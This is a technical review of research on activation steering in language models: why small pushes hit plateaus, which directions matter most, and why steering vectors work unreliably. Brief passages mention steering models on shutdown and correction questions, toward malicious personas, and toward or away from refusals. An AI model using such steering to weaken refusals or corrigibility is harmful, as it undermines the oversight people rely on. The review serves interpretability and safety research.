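This is the equation of a superellipse, a curve that is an ellipse at p = 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p grows. The value of p is fitted to measurements of α for many mixtures. For a wealth direction and a gender direction, the best fit was p = 2.40.

Suppose the network is equally sensitive to both directions, so α₁ = α₂, and mix them equally. Then cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2. Writing s for sin α / sin α₁, which is how far the mixture has to be pushed compared with a pure direction, the equation becomes

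2 (s/√2)^p = 1, so s = √2 · 2^(−1/p)

At p = 2 this is 1.00, so the mixture works as well as either direction alone. At p = 2.4 it is about 1.06. As p goes to infinity it approaches 1.41, because the network then responds only when one of the two components crosses its threshold. If each pure direction broke the plateau at 30 degrees, the equal mixture would break it at 30 degrees for p = 2, at 32 degrees for p = 2.4 and at 45 degrees in the limit.

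### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

With p = 2, the sum inside F can be written as

Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ · v)² = vᵀ A v, where A = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ fᵢᵀ

For an activation with d dimensions, A is a d × d matrix. It has at most d independent directions with a nonzero response (eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues), however many features go into the sum. If d is a few thousand, A cannot single out tens of thousands of features.

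The smallest case is three directions in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, with equal weights. For a perturbation of length 1, the three squared dot products add up to 1.5 whichever way it points, so the response doesn't reveal the three directions. With an exponent of p = 6 instead of 2, the total is 1.03 along each of the three directions and 0.84 halfway between two neighbours, so the response is largest along the three directions. An exponent above 2 isn't always enough for this. Here it has to exceed 4 because the three directions overlap so much, whereas nearly perpendicular directions in a large space interfere with one another far less.

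### What the exponents were

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted p for six kinds of direction in Gemma 2 9B. The contrastive directions are differences in means over matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They cover 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. MELBO directions come from an optimiser that searches for large downstream effects. PCA directions are the ones along which the activations vary most. The random-difference directions are computed in the same way as the contrastive ones but from pairs of unrelated texts, which makes them the strictest control. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the formula for an equal mixture to each mean.

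| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The three kinds of candidate feature have higher exponents than the three controls, although the interval for MELBO barely excludes 2. The comparison between contrastive and random-difference directions is the most informative because they differ only in the shared concept. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

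The contrastive result also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. Across these models and many changes to the set-up, including later layers and other measures of the response, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The effect is consistent but small. An equal mixture of two concepts needs only a few percent more push than either concept alone, whereas fully separate thresholds would require 41% more.

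One possible reason is that the candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. Nobody knows the real features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a toy network whose features are all known. The network is designed to remove noise from its input and has 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features. Along the true feature directions, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4. In one example, the plateau ended at perturbation sizes of 4.1 to 4.3 for single features, 4.7 for an equal mixture of two features, and 5.9 for random directions. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave exponents of only 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those in the language models.

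The researchers therefore think the measured exponents are probably lower bounds. That is reasonable if the language models contain such features, but we can't conclude that they do from the toy network. It has two layers, on-or-off features and an unusual activation function, and it only performs error correction. The researchers don't rely much on its exact numbers.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find a model's features by searching for directions that maximise p. Their early attempts found directions with high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p > 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

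### Other ways to get a plateau

Plateaus might simply reflect learned robustness. A network that has to predict varied text benefits from keeping its outputs steady when irrelevant details change, whether or not it stores more features than it has dimensions. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite earlier work that found low sensitivity around the training data in other neural networks. The growth of stable regions during training fits this explanation and error correction equally well.

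General robustness does not by itself predict that concept directions will have larger effects than their mixtures. However, the exponents do not require superposition, because a network with ten features on ten perpendicular axes, each with its own threshold, would also have p > 2. In a post accompanying their paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they cannot directly show that models compute in superposition, but they found a pattern that they believe such computation requires.

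*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open model families. A layer that partly cancels what the previous one wrote might also cancel part of an added vector, so some robustness may have even less to do with features.

Another possible explanation is that real activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Almost any random perturbation would then point off the surface, and later layers may correct this by bringing the activation back to it. This correction would not require a fixed list of feature directions.

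*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. The researchers built artificial activations by adding up sparse autoencoder directions, matching how often each direction is normally active and the angles between directions. The plateaus around these activations were weaker than those around real ones, whereas we would expect similar ones if a plateau only required a sparse collection of features. Real activations seem to have some further structure that the network responds to, though the autoencoder's directions may instead have been the wrong ones to combine.

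The exponents are harder to explain with the manifold account, because a mixture of the wealth and gender directions is less effective than either alone, while mixtures of random-difference directions show almost no such loss. Curvature might explain this, since a straight-line mixture of two directions along a curved surface can leave the surface, but nobody has tested it.

### Basins of attraction

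Activation space may also contain many separate basins, each drawing nearby activations towards similar outcomes. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around a circle and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the output changed slowly near real activations and fastest at about 90 degrees on either side of them.

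Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones also sat in such a slow zone. This differs from the early GPT-2 result, where artificial activations had no plateau, although the models and measurements also differed. Real and artificial activations differed when Finlayson and colleagues moved from one activation to another through several layers. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier, a stretch where the output changed quickly, while pairs of artificial activations mostly shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to nearly 1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

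Finlayson and colleagues also saw signs that artificial activations move back towards normal ones. Real activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, but artificial ones shrank at many layers. After passing through more layers, the artificial ones began to grow at close to the normal rate, which the researchers interpret as error correction spread over many layers. This evidence is indirect, because an activation can grow at the normal rate without having returned to a normal position.

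If basins matter for behaviour, a steering vector should work best when it moves the activation into the middle of the target basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the strength that placed the activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. Compared with the best fixed strength, this lowered the share of next tokens that were still not Chinese from 11.2% to 10.6% on Wikipedia text and from 8.2% to 6.6% on other web text. Picking the best strength for each token by trial lowered these figures to 4.4% and 3.9%, so the basin's position predicts only part of a vector's effect.

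## Why can a modest perturbation change the whole output?

Once a push is strong enough to leave the plateau, it can change the output far more than its size would suggest, as when the "love" vector turned an insult into a declaration of love. There are four plausible reasons. Later layers may respond very strongly to that particular direction, or the model may already be close to switching from one behaviour to another. A push can also rotate an activation so far that it weakens everything else the activation contains. Finally, a single changed token becomes part of the input for every later token.

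### Some directions have much larger effects

For a small push δ at one layer, the change at a later layer is approximately

change ≈ Jδ

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of local responses. Its entry in row i and column j is how fast the i-th number of the later activation changes as the j-th number of the earlier one changes.

A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular input directions, the right singular vectors, each with its own gain (its singular value). A push of length 1 along a direction with a gain of 10 moves the later activation by 10. As an invented example, take a space of 2,000 dimensions in which ten directions have a gain of 10 and all the others a gain of 0.1. A random push of length 1 spreads itself over all 2,000 directions and typically moves the later activation by only

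√((10 × 10² + 1,990 × 0.1²) / 2,000) ≈ 0.7

The same length of push therefore does about 14 times as much along one of the ten sensitive directions.

Real models seem to have this kind of imbalance. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) estimates the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to its last layer, averaged over 1,000 short prompts. The singular values fall quickly, so a few directions account for most of the gain. The paper warns that the remaining directions may still be meaningful or matter in some contexts. An average can also hide sensitivity, because opposite responses on two prompts cancel out.

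The sensitive directions sometimes correspond to recognisable words. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) examines a variant of the Jacobian for single prompts. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading singular vectors in Qwen 3 8B correspond to words such as "Bridge", "highway" and "Golden". When the same kind of matrix was computed on the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied to the start of a sentence about a painting, it pushed the continuation towards the bridge.

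### Searching for the most sensitive directions

Most steering vectors start from a concept that the experimenter has chosen. Mack instead looked for vectors that change the later activations as much as possible, whatever the resulting behaviour. The method, MELBO, takes its name from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. In simplified form, an optimiser searches for the vector θ that maximises

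Σ_t ‖h_t(θ) − h_t(0)‖, with ‖θ‖ = R

Here h_t(θ) is the activation of token t at a later layer when θ is added to the MLP output of an early layer, and R is a length the experimenter fixes in advance.

One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made a small base model (Qwen-1.8B) write out its reasoning, and the model's accuracy on other problems of the same type rose from 11% to 63%. Random vectors of the same length usually change only the wording of the answer, if anything, so most of the effect must come from the vector's direction.

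The vector's length, R, still has to be right. In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a score based on sentence similarity peaked at R = 0.7 and dropped sharply on either side. Larger values of R produced nonsense. The score is only a rough guide to whether a vector does something interesting.

For very small R, MELBO's search comes down to finding the leading right singular vector of J. A cheaper method, power steering, computes such vectors directly without ever writing out the full matrix:

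1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Compute Jv, the later layer's response to v.
3. Send that response back through the transposed matrix to get JᵀJv.
4. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies v's component along each singular vector by the square of that vector's gain. If the two largest gains are 3 and 1, the first component grows 9 times as much as the second in one round and 59,049 times as much over five rounds. In practice, the computation takes about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers, so it is feasible to try every pair.

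A search over 378 pairs of layers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base found a vector that raised accuracy on arithmetic questions from 6% to 90%. The model could already multiply, so the vector probably helped it use that skill. But accuracy on harder word problems fell from 79% to 68%, and a vector with a higher gain at the same layer did not help with the arithmetic. Gain measures how much later activations change, not whether the change is useful.

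In tests on questions about shutdown and correction in Qwen3-14B, power steering performed about as well as MELBO, which searches for steering vectors at full length. This is a little surprising, because power steering relies on a linear approximation. J describes the response to a tiny push, and plateaus can make that a poor guide to the response to a larger one.

Experiments that hold the length of a push fixed and change only its direction provide good causal evidence that direction matters. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), a study of eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, adds evidence about timing from experiments that disrupted groups of directions during generation. The study sets aside the unembedding direction of the token the model currently predicts and ranks the remaining directions by how much activations vary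 along them between prompts. Disrupting the most variable group changed the output immediately, and the model often went on to treat the prompt as a different task. Disrupting the next group changed the output only some tokens later and left the framing of the answer intact. The thousands of remaining low-variance directions were also necessary for generation, so a model is more sensitive to changes in some directions but still depends on the others.

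### Close to a tipping point

Even along a single direction, equal steps in strength can have very unequal effects. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this with a model of belief. If p is the probability that the language model shows some behaviour, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. They propose that

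log-odds = b + aα + gN^c

where b is the starting point, α is the steering strength and a is the effect of each unit of strength. N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The constants g and c describe how much those examples add, with c below 1 so that each new example counts for less. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior belief and the examples are evidence.

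Suppose the log-odds start at −6, each unit of strength adds 1.5, and the prompt contains no examples. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 1.5α)):

| Steering strength | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% |
| 8 | 6 | 99.8% |

The first two units of steering strength raise the probability by less than 5 percentage points and the next two raise it by 45, although both steps raise the log-odds by the same amount.

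Examples in the prompt lower the steering strength needed to reach a 50% chance of the behaviour. If g = 1 and c = 0.5, nine examples add 3 to the log-odds, so a strength of 2 is enough. Without steering, the prompt would need 36 examples. A vector that seems to do nothing on one prompt can therefore change the answer on another prompt that already makes the behaviour more likely.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. Using prompts with up to 128 examples, they asked the model whether it would say a given statement and measured the probability of the yes-or-no answer that fit the persona. After they fitted the formula's four constants, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many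 examples would be needed to reach the tipping point at each strength, with a correlation of 0.97.

The formula fits the data well, but this doesn't show that the network stores a belief. With only two possible answers, the softmax turns the difference between their logits into an S-shaped probability, so any vector that shifts this difference steadily as its strength increases would produce the same curve. A more informative result is that the effects of steering and examples add in log-odds, with the same value of a at every prompt length. The formula also describes averages over many questions better than individual answers. It fails at large steering strengths, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

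### Why more steering can make a word less likely

The belief model treats a behaviour as present or absent, but a language model chooses each token from thousands of options. As steering gets stronger, the probability of a given token can rise and then fall. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives this rise and fall from a highly simplified language model, which has no attention or MLP layers, only a vector for each context and a matrix that turns the vector into token scores. The derivation also assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that training is perfect.

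Under these assumptions, steering with a difference-in-means vector has a simple effect. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in contexts that express the target concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. The logits of a perfectly trained model equal the log-probabilities up to a constant, so adding αv adds αM(z) to each token's score, again up to a constant. The new probability is

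p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) e^(αM(z))

Steering raises a token's probability as long as its M is above the current average M of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. But steering also shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises that average. The average eventually exceeds the M of most tokens, and only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

In a made-up example, a vector for joy affects the probabilities of three words. "Fine" starts at 90% with M = 0, "pleasant" at 9% with M = 1, and "ecstatic" at 1% with M = 2.

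| Steering strength | "fine" | "pleasant" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The probability of "pleasant" more than triples and then falls almost to zero. Someone who measured only that word might conclude that a strength of 6 makes the output less joyful.

The theory also predicts how steering affects cross-entropy, which measures how well the model predicts text in general (lower is better). A perfectly trained model already has the minimum cross-entropy, so a small push in either direction increases it, and the increase grows with α² at first. In a real transformer, the increase then levels off because normalisation limits how much later layers can add to the activation. At very large strengths the steering vector dominates the final activation, and the next-token probabilities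 no longer depend on the prompt.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. They saw the rise and fall in individual tokens, and in every model the cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering strength. To measure how often a concept appeared in generated text, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another language model judge them. The curves of concept frequency against strength were mostly S-shaped. In some exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

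The derivation predicts that the tokens with the most extreme M will dominate at high strength. This held when the researchers steered at the final layer, but generally not when they steered at intermediate layers. The simplified model has no later layers to transform the vector, which is also why it can't produce a plateau. The experiments establish that changing the strength causes non-monotonic changes in the output, but the proposed explanation rests on a theory that leaves out most of the network.

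### Turning an activation and lengthening it

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction of an activation and its length (its norm). For an activation of length r and a push of length p at right angles to it,

angle = arctan(p / r), new length = √(r² + p²)

If the activation's length r is 100, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns it by 5.7 degrees and lengthens it to 100.5. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 100 turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it to 141.

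The next attention block or MLP reads a normalised copy. Normalising removes the increase in length to 141 but keeps the change in direction. In the normalised copy, the original content keeps 99.5% of its former length after the smaller push, but only 71% after the larger one. The large push therefore weakens everything else the model has computed for that token.

The residual stream itself keeps its new length, and this affects later layers indirectly. An update of a given length changes the direction of a longer stream less. For example, a later layer's perpendicular update of length 30 turns a stream of length 100 by 16.7 degrees, but one of length 141 by only 12 degrees.

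Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of an activation's direction and length in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length performed close to chance.

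Because a model may not use everything a probe can read, their steering experiments are a more direct test. They replaced an activation of length r with

βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

where s is the steering direction and u is the perpendicular part of the original direction, both with length 1. The number γ is the cosine similarity between the new activation and the steering direction, and β multiplies the length. An experimenter can thus change β without changing the angle.

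At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 made the activation longer without changing its angle. This cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the steered behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The result goes against a common argument for steering by rotation alone, that keeping the original length protects the quality of the text. If an activation starts at right angles to s and ordinary addition takes it to γ = 0.7, it becomes 1.4 times as long. Forcing it back to its old length shrinks its original content to 71%.

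Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity to hold the steered concept alongside everything else. Based on the arithmetic above, it may instead be that later layers compute bad updates from a heavily steered input, and these updates do less damage in a longer stream. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also used only one layer per model and no β above 1.2. Restoring the original lengths after adding the same vector to every token hardly changed the results, so extra length does not always help.

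*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) also finds that changing an activation's direction usually does more damage than changing its length. In its experiments on Pythia-410M, a small open model, activations were moved the same distance either by turning them or by changing their length. At a distance of 1, where typical activations have lengths of 15 to 25, turning raised the prediction loss 42.9 times as much as changing length did. At distances of 10 or more, the ratio fell to about 1.7, probably because both changes had already done most of the damage they could. In a test of grammar, however, changing length lowered accuracy far more than turning did. A single number for "steering strength" therefore doesn't show how much of a change is in direction and how much is in length, though the two can have different effects.

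### One changed token changes the rest

A perturbation can produce a different answer by changing just one token, even if it does not grow inside the network. Rounding errors are a good test of this because they are tiny and have no meaning. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models on the same prompts while changing only the batch size, the number of prompts the computer processes together. In a common 16-bit number format, this moved the activations by about 1% of their length, and the disturbance hardly grew from layer to layer.

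The models always picked the most likely token, yet the first generated token changed for 2.1% of the prompts. At the twentieth token, the two runs differed in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, where the errors were thousands of times smaller, none of the 5,610 comparisons per model diverged.

A small perturbation can change which token is chosen when two tokens are nearly tied, and a long answer has many chances for a tie. If each token had a 1.4% chance of changing, about 25% of answers would diverge within 20 tokens and 76% within 100. Khatri also trained probes on the activations and compared their predictions between runs. At the twentieth token, the predictions differed in 0.15% of cases where the two runs had the same tokens at the positions checked, and in 12.9% of cases where they did not. Most of the later disagreement comes from the different text rather than from the rounding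 itself.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more abrupt process, in which the early layers either rapidly amplify a rounding error or eliminate it. This may be compatible with Khatri's account, since Khatri's first measurement came after the third layer and would have missed any earlier amplification.

Steering a single token can also have a lasting effect. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added vectors only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation and did less harm to general ability. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" and continued with a refusal, without further steering. Brief steering also changed how models formatted the final answer to a mathematics problem after they had written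 out their reasoning. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a vector for the last layer, and it acts mainly through the first generated token.

Such a brief push could last because the model continues from the words it has already written, or because later tokens keep attending to the altered activation. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments don't distinguish between these. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the attention route by editing the stored keys and values of a prompt token once, before generation begins. Every later token can attend to the edit, but once the edit changes a word, the text carries the effect as well.

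Text a model has already written can carry an influence forward after its source is removed. *Thought Branches* (2025) gave models a hint, let them write part of their reasoning, then removed the hint and resampled the rest. The hint had gradually influenced the reasoning without being mentioned, and its effect persisted after it was removed. That experiment used hints in the prompt rather than steering.

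A clean test for steering would be to copy the words of a steered answer into an unsteered run, without the altered activations, and see whether the behaviour continues. The refusal experiments by Cheng and colleagues come close to this. When the steered and unsteered runs read the same text, steering changed only about a quarter of Gemma's token choices. Some of the unchanged choices would be easy to predict in any text, but the earlier words of the refusal probably account for many of them.

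## Why does the same vector work on some prompts and fail on others?

Some prompts are closer than others to the point where the model's answer changes, so the same vector can change one answer and not another. This explains why a vector can have no visible effect, but not why it sometimes makes the intended behaviour less likely.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors often have the opposite of their intended effect. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 behaviours from multiple-choice questions and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of a line fitted to these differences, called steerability, is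 the change in the logit difference per unit of strength. A negative slope means that the vector steers the model away from the behaviour. For several behaviours, nearly half the questions had a negative slope.

The answer format caused part of the variation. Many vectors worked better when the desired answer had a particular label (A or B, Yes or No), even though the training questions used each label equally often. For example, the vector for one corrigibility dataset (about accepting correction) worked better when the desired answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. The labels explained a large share of the variation between questions for some behaviours, but most of it remains unexplained for others.

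Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

### When the training examples disagree

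A difference-in-means vector is the average of the difference vectors from all the training pairs, so it can hide how much they vary. Each pair contains the same question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The pair's difference vector is the first answer's activation minus the second's.

The two invented sets below both have a mean of (3, 0), so they produce the same steering vector. The table gives the distance between the two activations in each pair, before and after adding (3, 0) to the one without the behaviour.

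| Set | Difference vector | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| A | (3, −1) | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| A | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | (8, 6) | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| B | (−3, 4) | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| B | (4, −10) | 10.8 | 10.0 |

In set A, the vector moves every activation most of the way to its target. In set B, it moves the third activation only slightly closer to its target and the second further away.

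In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for this kind of disagreement in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 of the same behaviours. Steering moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector, which is 0.97 for set A and 0.19 for set B. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

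Disagreement among the differences also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in opposite directions cancel out. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences had equal lengths, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and 0.25, or angles of about 60 and 76 degrees. So even for a behaviour that steers well, most examples point well away from the average. Braun added each vector without rescaling it, so short vectors may explain some of the weak effects, but they can't explain the reversals.

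A second measure is how well the two classes of activations separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋) / 2)

The plus and minus signs stand for activations with and without the behaviour. If the means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily, so no single step suits most of the examples. A higher d′ also predicted better steering.

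Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. It is also possible that a good direction exists but averaging misses it. Classifiers trained on the activations found directions that separated the two classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But Braun tested these directions on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

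Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how strongly these predictors correlate with steerability in six newer models on 38 datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model, and the correlation for agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. Across all six models, the ratio's correlation was 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability.

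They also created artificial activations in which the true direction was known. In this data, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the averaged vector matched the true direction, and almost no correlation with how much the features overlapped. This suggests the ratio predicts how well steering works because it indicates whether averaging has found the right direction. However, the artificial data was built to have one true direction, and some behaviours in a real model may not have one.

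### Where the vector comes from

The text and the token from which the activations are read also matter. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text and the token in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models to mention a concept such as coffee, adopt a style, refuse, or give readable but wrong answers. A generation was a success if it showed the behaviour and stayed readable.

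| Text used to build the vector | Activation used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 47.6% |
| Instruction and question | Average of all tokens | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 24.8% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average of all tokens | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Last token | 21.6% |
| Answer only | Average of all tokens | 19.8% |

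These are the best results over a grid of layers and strengths, so a single fixed setting will probably give weaker results. In another test, with settings chosen on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still did better than the average over answers.

A common way to build a steering vector is to average activations over answers that show the behaviour, but this method ranked last. Ye and colleagues attribute this to timing. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to produce the behaviour, while an activation from a finished answer partly reflects what the model has already written. In 16 tasks such as giving a word's opposite, vectors taken just before the answer also worked far better than vectors taken from text that included it. In free text, what the model is about to write is harder to separate from what it has already written, because a model that has started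 writing in a style is also preparing to continue it.

Activations taken just before the behaviour still contain a lot of unrelated information. If a prompt tells the model to talk about dogs and ends with the half-finished sentence "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", the activation at "my" reflects both the dog instruction and the sentence itself. Ye and colleagues therefore subtracted the activation that the same question and half-sentence produce without the instruction. This raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60% to 86% in Gemma 2 9B, from 35% to 55% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 58% to 73% in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with ordinary subtraction of contrasting examples.

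Braun's results seem to conflict with this. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the vectors steered about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. Braun scored a single answer token, whereas Ye and colleagues scored whole responses, so the choice of source may matter more for free text.

### Do failures come from leaving the normal range?

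A fixed steering strength can be too small for one token and too large for another. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the largest strength for each token that keeps the activation within the range typical of the target behaviour. It defines this range using the Mahalanobis distance, which is a point's distance from the average relative to the normal spread in each direction, and sets the limit so that 95% of the target examples fall inside it.

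In one dimension, suppose activations with the behaviour average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is two standard deviations above the average, or 14. A token whose activation is 4 can then move up by as much as 10, and one at 9 by as much as 5. Adding a fixed 8 to both would put the first at 12, within the limit, and the second at 17, above it.

If steering fails because activations leave their normal range, this limit should prevent the failures. Vogels and colleagues scored each method by the share of unwanted answers it corrected, with negative scores when it made good answers worse. In open-ended writing, the adaptive method averaged 0.43 to 0.64, depending on the model, compared with 0.26 to 0.41 for a fixed strength of 1. Perplexity was slightly higher with the adaptive method.

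The clearest support comes from MERA, a competing method that also adapts the strength but has no such limit. When MERA was used to change whether Gemma 2 2B refused requests, the model produced fragments like "here for the Here Here", with a perplexity of 18.1 against 7.9 for the limited method. Average strength doesn't fully explain this, because MERA used the same average strength, 0.28, on another task and the text stayed fluent.

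Other failures happened despite the limit. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the adaptive method cut Qwen 2.5 7B's share of correct answers roughly in half. Loosening the limit also slightly improved steering in Gemma 2 2B. Leaving the normal range is therefore a good explanation for incoherent text, but a weaker one for vectors that have no effect or the opposite effect. The test isn't conclusive, because the limit covers only the directions that account for about 40% of the variance, and when the steering vector can't bring an activation into the range, the method uses the nearest point outside it.

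### Side effects and other models

A vector can produce the intended behaviour and still make the answer worse. In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues found that responses followed the user's instruction less well as the strength increased, for every steering method they tested. The damage can be small at modest strengths. According to Braun, the vectors of Panickssery and colleagues lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of 1 and −1. The geometric predictors offer little guidance about this damage because Bhattarai and Alhanai measured only the choice between two answers. A vector that scores well on their measures could still harm fluency or other tasks.

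A method that works on one model may also fail on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, use activations from prompts that demonstrate a task. The third, DoLa, compares the predictions of early and late layers and adds no vector. These failures are therefore only indirect evidence about difference-in-means vectors. Tan and colleagues found that, with difference-in-means vectors, the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both of the models they tested, but two models are too few to show that this holds generally.

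### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

AXBENCH compared steering with its main alternatives on 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Average score |
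|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained low-rank edit to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (a trained low-rank change to the weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reproduced the prompting result, measuring a score of 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, where Wu and colleagues had reported about 1.07. The choice of concepts is more disputed. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the concepts come from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and that the test prompts were not written to test particular concepts.

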